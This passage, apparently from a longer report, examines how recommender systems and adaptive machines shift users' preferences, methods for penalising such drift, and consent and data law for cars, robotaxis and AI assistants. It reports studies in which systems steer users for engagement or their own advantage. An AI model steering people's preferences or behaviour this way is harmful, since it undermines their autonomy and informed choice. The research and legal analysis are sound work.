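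The simulation can't show that real news feeds change users' interests, because Krueger and colleagues wrote those changes into it. It does show how a company could reintroduce planning by accident. If engineers train a feed to predict the next click, but then keep whichever version performed best over several months, their choice between versions acts as an outer loop. This loop would be much weaker than population-based training, with far fewer rounds of selection.

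Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own investments, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news feed. Krueger and colleagues also point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They often consider the first better, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

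### Predicting drift before a launch

The simulations above use rules the researchers wrote to describe how people change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues propose learning these rules from a platform's records instead, so that engineers can estimate how a new recommender would affect people before releasing it.

The records contain the list of items each user saw at every step and the item the user chose. The method learns from them as follows:

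1. A neural network takes in a user's history and produces an estimate of their current preferences, in the form of probabilities.
2. A fixed rule converts those preferences into the chance that the user will choose each item on the next list.
3. Training compares this prediction with the user's actual choice and adjusts the network to make the actual choice more likely.

The middle step is necessary because nobody can observe preferences directly. If u stands for the user's preferences and x for the features of an item, both as lists of numbers, the item's value to the user is x·u. The chance of choosing it is proportional to

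(share of the list made up of such items) × e^(β x·u)

where β sets how consistently people choose what they value most. Over many histories, the network picks up how preferences tend to move after different kinds of list.

To test a new recommender, engineers give the trained network a real user's history. The new recommender produces a list, the network predicts a choice from it, and the software adds both to the history as if they had happened. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible futures for the user. A variant estimates what someone wanted when they joined, then simulates how they would have changed with a different recommender from the start. This is useful because current users have already spent years with the old recommender.

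The network can predict the effects of a new recommender only if the records it learns from are varied enough. If every car in the commuter's fleet had shortened its gap at the same pace, the network could learn little from the data about how drivers change when a car keeps a two-second gap. Carroll and colleagues hope that platforms' records cover many past recommenders.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

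Predicting a change doesn't settle whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few *safe shifts* that they consider unlikely to cause much trouble, rather than defining which changes are harmful. A recommender that changes people in ways far from all of these shifts deserves a closer look.

They use two safe shifts. In one, people keep the preferences they started with. In the other, called *natural*, people's preferences change as they would if the recommender chose items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

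The measure of distance is how much less the user would have valued the same items with the safe preferences. A recommender with the penalty maximises the sum of three values for each item the user chooses:

x·u(current) + x·u(starting) + x·u(natural)

An ordinary recommender maximises only the first term, so it loses nothing by changing someone completely. With the other two terms, it also has to choose items that the person would have enjoyed without its influence. (Whether starting or natural preferences deserve this authority is a question about which preferences should count.)

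Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because researchers can check an estimate against a person's true preferences only in a simulation. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, with all users starting near 130 degrees. Users gradually shifted toward preferences that the items they expected to see would satisfy better. They chose more predictably in two areas of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there.

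The planning recommender drove most users into one small area. The short-sighted one pushed them the same way, but less strongly, and the random one let them drift slightly in the opposite direction. All three causes of drift therefore appear in one experiment. The table shows the value of what users chose, judged by each set of preferences:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
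|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning without a penalty produced the most engagement, but users would originally have seen no value in what they ended up choosing. Planning with the penalty did best by both safe standards. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and a company might well object to that.

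The high total for planning with the penalty isn't independent evidence that the penalty works, because the training aimed to maximise that total. The method also worked in a harder test, in which the recommender trained only on the network's imitation of the simulated users. With the penalty, the recommender scored 15.52 when tested on the simulated users, close to the network's estimate of 15.15. Without the penalty, it scored 3.36, while the network's estimate was 7.17. The network's estimates put the two recommenders in the right order but badly understated the harm done by the one without the penalty.

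Calling the random baseline "natural" also makes it sound more neutral than it is. If half of a platform's videos are gossip, a random feed is half gossip, and people could come to like gossip just from seeing it. The penalty is deliberately cautious, so it would apply to a feed that led someone to discover a love of opera, unless a random feed would have done the same.

### Users who resist, leave or play along

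The weakness of all these simulations is that the users change in the way the researchers decided they would. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which planning would help, and acknowledge that real settings may differ. They learn from data how preferences change, but still have to assume a rule for how people choose. Their estimates stayed fairly accurate when this rule was somewhat wrong, at least with one alternative rule in the same simulated world.

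Different psychological assumptions lead to different results. Besides mere exposure, *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* describes *hedonic adaptation*, in which people return to a baseline after a temporary change. If the gap the commuter is used to also moved 5% of the way back to a baseline of 1.5 seconds after each drive, the car's gap would settle at 1.2 seconds instead of falling without limit. The quick recovery in the German headway experiment suggests that real drivers may have some tendency to return to a baseline.

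People can also resist the system's influence on purpose. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations so that their tastes can return to normal. Jiang and colleagues' simulated user can't do this, and also doesn't get bored of seeing the same item repeatedly.

Leaving a platform protects the user but doesn't necessarily correct the system. In Krueger and colleagues' news feed, users who disliked the articles came back less, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user usually remained. The feed was scored on the accuracy of its predictions, so its score could improve when people who were hard to predict left. An engineer looking only at accuracy would see this as progress, though a company that also counted its users would notice the loss.

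There is good evidence that people try to steer recommenders. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a music player built for the experiment. Those told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. People also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they tried to steer recommendations in real life. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

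Steering gives people some control over the feedback loop, but it makes drift harder to measure, because a change in how people steer can look like a change in what they like. People's behaviour also depends on how they think the current algorithm works, so it may be a poor guide to what they would do with a new one. This is a serious problem for Carroll and colleagues' method, which assumes that people choose based on what they want at that moment.

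### Real people and a learning machine

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) let people and a machine adapt to each other in the laboratory. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on a number that the machine set and the participants couldn't see. The machine had a different goal, so both goals couldn't be fully met at once.

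In an experiment with 20 people, a machine continually adjusted a number it controlled to suit its own goal, in response to what the person was doing at that moment. The faster it adjusted, the better the outcome for the person. A machine that always reacts at once is predictable, and people learned to take advantage of this even though they couldn't see what it was doing.

Another 20 people faced a machine that tried slightly different rules for responding to them in pairs of trials, then adjusted its rule based on which had produced the better result for the machine. Over successive rounds, the outcome moved close to the machine's optimum, which left the participants worse off. They still made the bar as short as they could given the machine's rule, but the machine had adjusted that rule to its own advantage. It only needed to observe their responses to do this, and never estimated what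 they wanted.

This is direct evidence that a learning machine can steer people who are competently pursuing their own goals. The evidence concerns their actions rather than their tastes, because the researchers gave participants a goal that never changed. Participants could in principle have studied the machine's strategy and countered it, but the researchers saw no sign that they did.

Tests of learning cars still mostly rely on simulated passengers. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a car adjusted its driving to passengers' simulated reactions, and their average emotional state improved in seven of nine scenarios. The reactions of one passenger, Alice, gave more weight to speed than to motion sickness. In the scenario where she was least prone to sickness, the car's average speed therefore rose from 17.3 to 18.8 metres per second, and her average sickness score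 rose from 0.24 to 0.39. The score remained low, but the learning rule set no limit on it. The car made Alice feel slightly sicker even though it was not planning to change her and her preferences stayed the same.

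## What users agree to, and whether it counts as consent

Unlike simulated passengers, real users have usually agreed to something. The commuter ticked a box when she linked her car to its app, and a chatbot user clicked "Accept" when new terms covered the text box. Whether this agreement justifies learning from their reactions depends on what they knew and whether they could have refused.

### The conditions of valid consent

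Medical ethics and data protection law use similar conditions. Applied to the commuter's car, they are roughly these:

- The company discloses what it records, what for, and who else will get it.
- She understands this well enough to foresee the main consequences.
- She agrees voluntarily, without losing something unrelated to the data if she refuses.
- Her agreement covers a specific purpose, and a new purpose needs a new agreement.
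- She can withdraw later.

It is difficult to disclose what a learning system will do, because its makers don't know in advance what it will learn. When the commuter agrees, nobody can tell her that in three months her car will follow lorries at 1.6 seconds. The company can still tell her that the gap depends on how she uses the pedals, that it will never fall below 1.2 seconds, and that other people's cars will learn from her too. She learns none of this from a promise to "improve our services". Even with good disclosure, users may not understand the system. Participants in the Porsche simulator study knew that the systems adjusted to them, and still complained that the car didn't explain its behaviour.

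Whether the driver's consent is voluntary depends on what the company bundles together. The car needs her data to adapt to her, so she can hardly demand that it adapt and refuse to share the data. But the company doesn't need her data in particular for the shared model, because it can learn from other drivers. If declining to contribute to the shared model also switches off her personal settings, her agreement mainly shows that she wants a car that suits her.

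### Reactions people can't withhold

A pedal press is at least deliberate. A racing pulse or a frown isn't, and prototypes that read passengers' bodies depend on such signals.

People can validly consent to someone recording a reaction they can't control, as patients do when a nurse takes their blood pressure. But they lose a protection that drivers and viewers have, which is the chance to refuse later by withholding a reaction. A driver who dislikes what her car is learning can leave the pedals alone. A passenger can't stop her pulse from rising when she reads a worrying message, and the car may then learn something about her that has nothing to do with its driving. Her earlier permission has to cover everything, which is a good reason to ask for it separately from the terms of the ride and to put an off switch within her reach.

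Pauses in a feed fall somewhere in between. A viewer could avoid lingering over posts that appal her, but only by watching herself all the time, which few people would call a practical way to refuse.

### A yes that the system helped to produce

Suppose that after six months the car prompts the commuter to keep or change its current settings, and she keeps them. She now knows how the system drives, so in one respect this is better consent than she gave on the first day. But if the car has accustomed her to a shorter gap, it has also influenced her choice.

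Influence alone doesn't invalidate consent. People can consent to a second piano lesson even though the first one influenced them. The driver's yes is weaker if she never agreed to the kind of change that led to it, or if she no longer has a real alternative to compare it with. The company could deal with both problems by telling her the range of possible changes at the start, and by letting her drive with the original gap for a week before it asks again. If she then chooses 1.6 seconds, her consent is stronger. Her choice still can't show what she would have wanted without the car, but consent requires only that she know what she is agreeing to and be able to refuse.

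Companies can also train the consent request itself on users' reactions, much as they train a feed. If a company tries ten versions of a consent screen and keeps the one that most people accept, the acceptance rate partly measures how persuasive the screen is. An assistant that asks for permission in conversation could be even more persuasive, since people in the experiments on flattery trusted the flattering model more.

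### Waymo's policy

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, updated its privacy policy on 25 August 2026. The company records video inside the car during trips, but records sound there only when a rider is on a voice call with its support staff or has chosen to switch on the microphones (Waymo, 2026).

For Europe, the policy lists a legal ground for each use of data. One of them is *legitimate interests*, which lets a company use personal data without consent after weighing its own interests against the user's. Four of the uses matter most here:

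| Purpose | Data used | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Research, and developing or improving services | Vehicle cameras and microphones, app use, device information, survey answers | Consent where the law requires it, otherwise legitimate interests |
| Providing, maintaining and improving services, including testing and research | Vehicle cameras and microphones, location, app use, device information, log files | Legal obligation or legitimate interests |
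| Making maps, and testing and improving the vehicles | Vehicle cameras and microphones | Legitimate interests |
| Personalising services and advertising | Account details, preferred locations, app use, inferences | Consent where the law requires it, otherwise legitimate interests |

The first two rows overlap, but only the first mentions consent, so a rider can't tell from the policy whether Waymo would need her permission to study cabin video to improve the ride. None of these rows distinguishes cameras inside the car from those outside, although map-making presumably relies on the outside ones.

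Waymo's policy permits research on video of passengers. It doesn't show that Waymo reads their faces to judge their comfort, or that the car adapts to individual riders' reactions. The policy doesn't list camera data among the data used for personalisation, which is some evidence that the car doesn't adapt in this way. It also doesn't explicitly mention training AI.

In April 2025 Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in companies' software, posted a screenshot of a Waymo settings page. Gizmodo's *Waymo Considering Using In-Vehicle Cameras to Sell Ads and Train Its AI* reported that the page offered riders a way to stop Waymo or its affiliates from training generative AI on their personal information, including interior camera data associated with their identity. The page also mentioned sharing data to tailor advertising.

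Waymo replied that the page contained placeholder text that misdescribed the feature. It said the feature would let riders opt out of data collection for machine learning and wouldn't change the privacy policy. The company said the data helped train models for safety and had other uses, such as checking that cars were clean and finding lost items. It added that its systems were not designed to identify individuals from this data and that it had no plans to use it for targeted advertising.

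The reply disputes the wording about generative AI and advertising but confirms that Waymo trains models on riders' data. It leaves open whether the models that drive the car learn from passengers' reactions. The choices listed in the August 2026 policy don't include the planned opt-out. The opt-out described in Waymo's *Do not sell or share my data* covers only disclosure to third parties for advertising and applies to one app on one device.

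By the usual conditions, this consent is weak. The policy discloses that cameras are recording, but "research" and "improve" are too broad to be specific purposes. Riders may also not take in what they accept. In *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026), Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist who has used the service, says that something about riding with nobody else in the car "makes you think it's private." Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, told Neuman that it was unclear how much passengers are reminded of the monitoring, and that most likely nobody tells them everything about how the data will be used.

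Waymo has a reasonable case for some recording. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares the cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror, and a company needs some way to find out who slashed the seats. That argument supports keeping footage long enough to deal with damage or an emergency. Training on footage of uneventful rides needs a separate justification.

### Consent and its alternatives in European law

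The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides six legal grounds for using personal data, and consent is only one of them. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how AI developers may rely on legitimate interests instead. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators.) A company has to pass three tests:

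1. It must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as developing a conversational assistant.
2. It must need the data for this, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same result.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own.

For the commuter's car, the second test might allow the company to collect pedal positions and distances but not her exact location, if the location adds nothing. The third depends partly on what she could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, mentioning AI training in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean that people can expect it. It may also matter whether users knew they were giving a system data so that it could adapt to them, and whether the data changes only a personal profile, which affects their own service, or a shared model, which affects everyone's.

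In a 2023 case about Meta, which the EDPB cites, the EU's highest court accepted that "product improvement" could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could override users' rights, given the scale of Meta's processing and its effect on users, particularly if the user was a child.

The rules for cars are stricter. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) treat a connected car like a smartphone. A company normally needs the user's consent before reading information stored in the car, unless it strictly needs the information to provide an online service the user has asked for. Consent must be separate from the contract to buy or lease the car. It also doesn't cover new purposes, so a carmaker that collected data for maintenance can't pass it to an insurer to build driver profiles without asking again.

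On this reading, a driver who switches on a connected service that adapts to her might not need to give further consent for the data the service strictly needs. Adding her overrides to a shared model would be harder to justify on that basis, because the car could adapt to her without doing so. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2020) complained that the draft guidelines would leave companies few grounds for using car data other than consent and contract. The guidelines mostly don't cover shared transport, though they note that many of their principles apply to it, so they don't settle whether Waymo may rely on legitimate interests.

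A proposed new GDPR article on AI would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI systems using personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). People would keep their right to object. The EU's member states included the article in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027.

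Commentators disagree about how much the article would change. KIberblick says that companies would still have to weigh users' interests, because the existing ground requires it. If so, the article mostly confirms what many companies already do. The privacy group noyb, led by Max Schrems, argues that the law would in effect assume that the company's interest wins, which would deprive the third test of most of its force. Noyb's *AI* (2026) warns that the rule would reach people who have never been customers of an AI company, and chats they wrote decades ago.

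### Rules on emotion recognition and manipulation

The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of AI whether or not people consent. It bans systems that infer emotions from people's faces, voices or other bodily data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban therefore doesn't cover an ordinary robotaxi passenger. It could cover a delivery driver whose employer monitors her mood, though a system that only detects tiredness falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition.

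Where emotion recognition is legal, companies have to tell people that they are using it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and as the National Law Review notes, that year's amendment to the Act didn't delay it. A notice in the cabin would satisfy this duty even if the passenger objected, although the GDPR might still require her consent. The amendment did postpone the stricter duties for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 16 months, to December 2027, for the group of uses that includes emotion recognition.

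According to the same source, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and Reed Smith gives 2 August 2026 as the date their enforcement formally starts.

One of those bans, on manipulation, applies when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

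Most preference drift probably falls outside these bans. A cruise control that shortens its gap to the car ahead by 0.008 seconds each drive could eventually cause a serious crash, but it isn't obviously using a manipulative technique. A feed that learns to make its users more predictable is a harder case. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objective, so the company isn't exempt just because nobody planned the distortion. A regulator would still have to identify the technique and show significant harm, which would be difficult with the kind of evidence feed experiments provide.

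### The order against General Motors

The United States has no general law like the GDPR, so regulators often act against one company at a time. The settlement over General Motors' sale of driving data bans the company from giving the data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, according to the FTC, the company must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles, with exceptions such as giving a car's location to emergency services. It must also let people request a copy of their data and ask for its deletion.

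The FTC alleged that General Motors signed drivers up through a misleading enrolment process. Those drivers may well have clicked "yes", so the order requires more than a click. A learning cruise control that uses data from General Motors cars seems to fall under the consent rule, since the rule covers the use of data as well as its sale. The rule doesn't apply to other carmakers.

### Training and advertising terms for assistants

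The companies behind the main AI assistants let individual users stop some or all training on their conversations, but the defaults and exceptions differ. Companies revise these terms often, so the table describes what they had announced by early 2026.

| Company | Training on individual users' chats | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On unless the user switches it off | Planned tests on the free and cheapest versions in the US, with a way to turn off personalised ads |
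| Anthropic | Users choose, but the switch was already on when existing users saw the new terms | None in Claude |
| Google | On for adults unless they switch off saved activity, and staff may review some chats | Separate from the training setting |
| Meta | Uses conversations with its assistant to improve its AI | Uses those conversations to personalise ads in most countries, with no separate opt-out |

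In August 2025, Anthropic, which had not trained Claude on consumers' chats by default, began asking users whether they would allow it. It said it would keep chats for up to five years if users allowed training and for 30 days if they refused. The company asked everyone rather than changing its terms silently, but anyone who clicked the large "Accept" button without touching the small switch had agreed to training.

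OpenAI's terms allow the company to train on an entire conversation if a user gives one answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if she has switched training off. She may have meant only to report a wrong date, but her rating also serves as permission to use everything she wrote before it, perhaps including details she switched training off to protect. A company could easily ask, when she rates an answer, whether she wants to send the whole conversation or only that answer.

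Meta's terms combine purposes that would have to be separated to meet the conditions of consent. From December 2025, a person who asked Meta's assistant about hiking could expect to see ads for boots on Instagram. The company excluded sensitive topics such as health and religion from ad targeting, and at first did not apply the change in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Users elsewhere who did not want their conversations used for advertising had to avoid the assistant.

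Business customers generally get better terms. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, so a company's employees automatically get the protection that private users have to find in a settings menu. Businesses can insist on this because they have lawyers and can take large contracts elsewhere. Private users would probably say they care about confidentiality just as much.

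### People who accepted nothing

When the commuter orders a robotaxi and a friend rides along, the cabin camera records them both, but only the commuter has accepted the terms. The EDPB warns in its guidelines on cars that companies might inform only a vehicle's owner, and that consent is hard to obtain from drivers and passengers who have no connection with the owner. A short message on the cabin screen at the start of each ride would at least inform everyone. Letting any passenger stop the video from being used for training would go further, and wouldn't interfere with recording for safety.

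Children can't give the same consent as adults, and they are poorly placed to notice what a system is teaching them. Waymo offers accounts for teenagers in some places, and may share their live location and trip history with the parent who invited them. This sharing can protect a teenager, but it also reduces her privacy. In the incident Neuman describes, Waymo disabled a car in California and called the police on two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Few people would object to a response to what sounded like gunfire, but a parent who agrees to monitoring for safety hasn't agreed to let a company train its models on the child's behaviour.

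People outside the car have no opportunity to agree. Waymo says in its policy that the data its vehicles collect may include faces and licence plates, and it provides a form for people who don't have an account. Waymo's *Exercising your privacy rights* links to one for UK residents recorded by its cars' external sensors. These forms help people who noticed the car and know what to look for, but most pedestrians won't fill one in. Asking each of them for consent would be impossible, so recording them needs a different justification. Cameras that detect pedestrians help protect them, which is a strong reason to record them but does little to justify keeping recognisable faces for longer than the task requires.

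Other road users also bear some of the consequences of what the car learns. When the simulated car had an impatient passenger, it stopped 1.67 metres from a pedestrian, so the passenger's wishes affected how much space the pedestrian got. The passenger can't consent for the pedestrian, so safety limits for people outside the car shouldn't depend on the passenger's settings.

Conversations with assistants raise the same problem less visibly. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may paste in her sister's messages. Her training setting also determines whether those messages can be used for training.

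### What withdrawal can undo

Withdrawing consent is simple if the system has only stored the data. Once the data has changed something, the result depends on what it changed:

| What the company or user has | What withdrawal can do |
|---|---|
| Reactions still to come | Stop the company from recording them |
| Stored recordings | Lead to their deletion |
| A personal profile | Reset it or delete it |
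| Data already passed to others | Depends on whether they cooperate |
| A trained shared model | Little, unless the company retrains or alters it |
| The user's own changed habits | Nothing directly |

Deleting stored data also has limits. According to Just Auto, carmakers argue that drivers shouldn't be able to erase records such as fault codes, because the law requires manufacturers and inspectors to check that cars are safe. This argument is convincing for records of a faulty brake, but not for records of how impatiently someone overtakes.

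A shared model has no separate entry for the commuter that anyone could delete. The company can exclude her data the next time it trains a model from scratch, or try to remove its influence from the existing one. Until then, other drivers will keep using a model that she helped to train. Anthropic states in its terms that if users switch training off, it will leave their chats out of future training, but that models it has already trained, and training already under way, may still include them.

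How much this matters depends on the data. One driver has so little influence on the average gap that she would not notice if it were removed. But a chat can contain a rare name or a medical history that the model might reproduce, which could expose someone even if the chat has little influence on the model as a whole. Under the EDPB's opinion on AI, a model is therefore anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The GDPR no longer applies to running a model that passes this test, and withdrawing consent no longer affects it.

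European regulators can, in principle, order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase some or all of the data, or even the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. A user who consented and later withdrew her consent is in a weaker position, because withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful.

The most practical protection comes before training. The EDPB suggests that companies wait a reasonable time between collecting data and using it, so that people can object, and that they let people opt out without giving a reason. The ordinary right to object is narrower, since users must base their objection on their particular situation and companies can sometimes refuse. But a waiting period is hard to combine with fast learning. Cursor's programming assistant could go from users' reactions to a new model in about five hours, and few users would change their minds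 that quickly. A company that wants both fast learning and a waiting period could adapt personal profiles at once and wait a month before adding data to the shared model.

Stopping the recording also won't restore the commuter's old driving habits. If she wants the original gap back, she may need time to get used to it again.

### Learning compared with an untested change

In January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. Some saw fewer positive posts from friends and others saw fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported that people whose feeds were less positive used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in a thousand. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After an outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully met the principles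 of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Defenders of such experiments point out that Facebook constantly changed its ranking anyway. If it had shown everyone fewer positive posts without measuring the effect, more people would have been exposed to the change and nobody would have learned anything from it, yet Facebook would probably have faced less criticism.

Meyer and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety steps. Many participants accepted printing the steps on doctors' badges or putting them on posters, but objected to randomly assigning patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives. Some objectors mentioned the lack of consent, although imposing one measure on every patient wouldn't have involved consent either.

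The aversion may be less general than this suggests. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) found that people didn't dislike companies' experiments more than they disliked the worst version being tested. On this account, people were angry at Facebook mostly for making feeds gloomier, and random assignment added little to their anger. But when Heck and colleagues (2020) asked the same people to rate both the policies and the test, some rated the test below the policy they liked least. People seem to object for different reasons, and their discomfort alone doesn't show that an experiment needs more consent.

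With a learning car, it helps to consider the risk to the driver separately from the use of her data. If a carmaker shortens the following gap in all its cars to 1.6 seconds without a trial, every driver faces the new risk. A trial with a few drivers who can switch the change off exposes fewer people and may reveal a problem. Requiring consent for the trial but not for the general change would reward the company for not testing it. For drivers' exposure to risk, both need the same safety limits, and a risky change needs consent whether or not anyone measures the result.

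Continuous learning also differs from a one-off experiment in that it has no end date, keeps records of individuals, and repeatedly selects whatever produces the reaction it scores. An untested redesign does none of this. In the laboratory, a machine moved people's behaviour to its own advantage merely by observing their responses, which an untested redesign couldn't have done. The case for asking more of learning systems therefore rests on the recording and the repeated selection, and testing on users adds little to it.

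### Opting in and opting out

Supporters of strict opt-in argue that silence isn't agreement, and that the company should have to ask because it wants the data and has the lawyers. Suppose 1,000 drivers get a learning cruise control and only 200 look at the data setting. Half of those choose to contribute and half refuse. The company gets data from 100 drivers with opt-in and 900 with opt-out, and the dispute is about the 800 who never decided.

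Supporters of opt-out with safeguards reply that asking everyone about everything makes people click without reading. They can also argue that relying on volunteers makes the product worse for others. If the 100 volunteers are mostly enthusiasts who like brisk acceleration, everyone else will get a car designed for enthusiasts. This is a serious argument when the data makes the product safer, but it assumes that refusing is easy and carries no penalty. It also can't justify every use of the data, because a company that sells it can't claim that the sale benefits drivers.

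Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* focuses on how information flows rather than on whether the user clicked to agree. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information, including who receives it and on what terms. The theory explains why the commuter's pedal press can properly go to her cruise control but not to her insurer, even though the data is the same. It also offers some guidance about pedestrians, who can't consent to anything.

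The theory works less well where norms are still forming. For example, riders who compare a robotaxi to a taxi expect someone to keep an eye on them, while riders who compare it to their own car don't. Norms can also drift, as tolerance does. If riders get used to cameras because companies installed them, the practice has partly produced the acceptance that is supposed to justify it. Nissenbaum allows for this by asking whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting, so familiarity alone isn't enough to justify it.

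These positions are easier to reconcile for particular kinds of data than in general. Opt-out seems sufficient for learning from pedal presses to improve the cruise control, as long as drivers know about the learning and keep every function if they refuse. Recording faces, heart rates and private conversations should require opt-in, because people can't easily control what they reveal or take it back after training. Selling data to insurers and advertisers should also require opt-in, because few drivers would expect it.

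### Payment and bargaining

Users can give fully informed consent and still get a bad deal. Arrieta-Ibarra, Lanier, Weyl and colleagues (2018) proposed treating data as labour. Companies depend on the examples users produce, so users should share in the value instead of getting only a free service. Payment would also reward people who contribute much more than others, such as those who patiently explain an assistant's mistakes.

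Paying users for their reactions may earn each of them little. If a carmaker gained $20 million a year from the overrides of four million drivers and gave them all of it, each would receive $5. Payment could also spoil the data. A driver who earned a few cents per correction would have a reason to press the pedal when nothing was wrong, and a viewer paid for her reactions might react to everything. A flat payment for taking part avoids this, but it could still lead poorer users to give up privacy that richer ones keep. Paying drivers also does not compensate pedestrians.

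Collective bargaining addresses individual drivers' lack of leverage. One driver who refuses to contribute has almost no effect on a shared model, so the company has no reason to negotiate with her unless many others, say half a million, refuse too. An association of drivers could employ people to read the terms. It could also ask for things that no individual can get, such as a limit on how far the car may shift its gap, a waiting period before training, or an independent check on whether drivers are better off.

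Such an association would have to decide whom it represents. Brisk drivers and cautious ones want different defaults, and an agreement that suits the majority could leave a minority with a worse car, so each member would need to keep the right to refuse. Bargaining works only if users can credibly withhold their data, which is easier for drivers with an off switch than for people whose friends are all on one platform. Businesses already get better terms for their chats than individuals do, which suggests that AI companies offer more when a customer has enough to withhold.

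## Which preferences should count when preferences change

A rider can understand and accept everything a company does with her reactions and still end up with a car that doesn't suit her. If the car has also changed what she likes, it is hard to tell whether it suits her.

Suppose the commuter stops driving in January and starts taking an automated car to work. It normally stays two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. One day it closes to 1.2 seconds, and she hates it. From February the car shortens its usual gap by a hundredth of a second each weekday morning. By June it keeps 1.2 seconds, and she likes it. In each month she rates both gaps out of 10:

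| | Two seconds | 1.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings in January | 8 | 3 |
| Her ratings in June | 5 | 9 |

Suppose also, for now, that the shorter gap puts nobody else at risk. Whether the car has served her well then depends on whose judgment counts.

### Her earlier, present and later selves

Judged by her January ratings, the car has served her badly, because it replaced a gap she rated 8 with one she rated 3. An advantage of using these ratings is that the car had little chance to influence them.

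People sometimes want their earlier wishes to prevail. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Alice's earlier self has some claim to be obeyed because she foresaw the change and, unlike the rider, gave an instruction about it. If earlier selves always prevailed, someone who disliked olives at 20 but later came to enjoy them would still count as badly served whenever she was given them.

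Her present self judges each trip by the preferences she has at the time. The daily changes were tiny, so she may never have had a trip she would rate below 7, and by this standard the car did well all along. This standard takes account of what the person actually sitting in the car wants, but it also allows the car to change her preferences by any amount, provided it does so gradually enough.

Looking back in June, she is glad the car changed. People often judge better in hindsight, as when an adult is grateful for swimming lessons she dreaded. But here the car helped shape the preferences she now judges it by. The same problem affects a well-known test for *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Richard Pettigrew, 2023)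 discusses a problem that L. A. Paul and Sunstein later raised. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because her values have changed.

Paul calls such experiences *personally transformative*. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Paul argues that people can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, and that it may change what they care about, so they can't choose simply by comparing how much they would like each life. A prospective parent at least knows that she faces a momentous choice, whereas the rider went through 80 changes of a hundredth of a second each, and nobody asked her whether she wanted to start to like close following.

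### A weighted compromise

Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. He proposes that a person making a decision should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values, and choose by a weighted average of what all those selves want.

If the rider's January and June selves count equally, a two-second gap scores 6.5 and a 1.2-second gap scores 6, so the car has made things slightly worse. If the January self gets less than four-ninths of the weight, the 1.2-second gap scores higher. Someone therefore has to set the weights before this compromise can be used to judge which gap is better.

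Weighting her preferences by how long she held them would be a mistake here. If every month counted equally, four months of her new tastes would outweigh three months of her old ones, so a system could tip the result by changing people's tastes early and keeping them changed. Pettigrew's theory is for people making their own decisions, who have less opportunity to tip the result this way.

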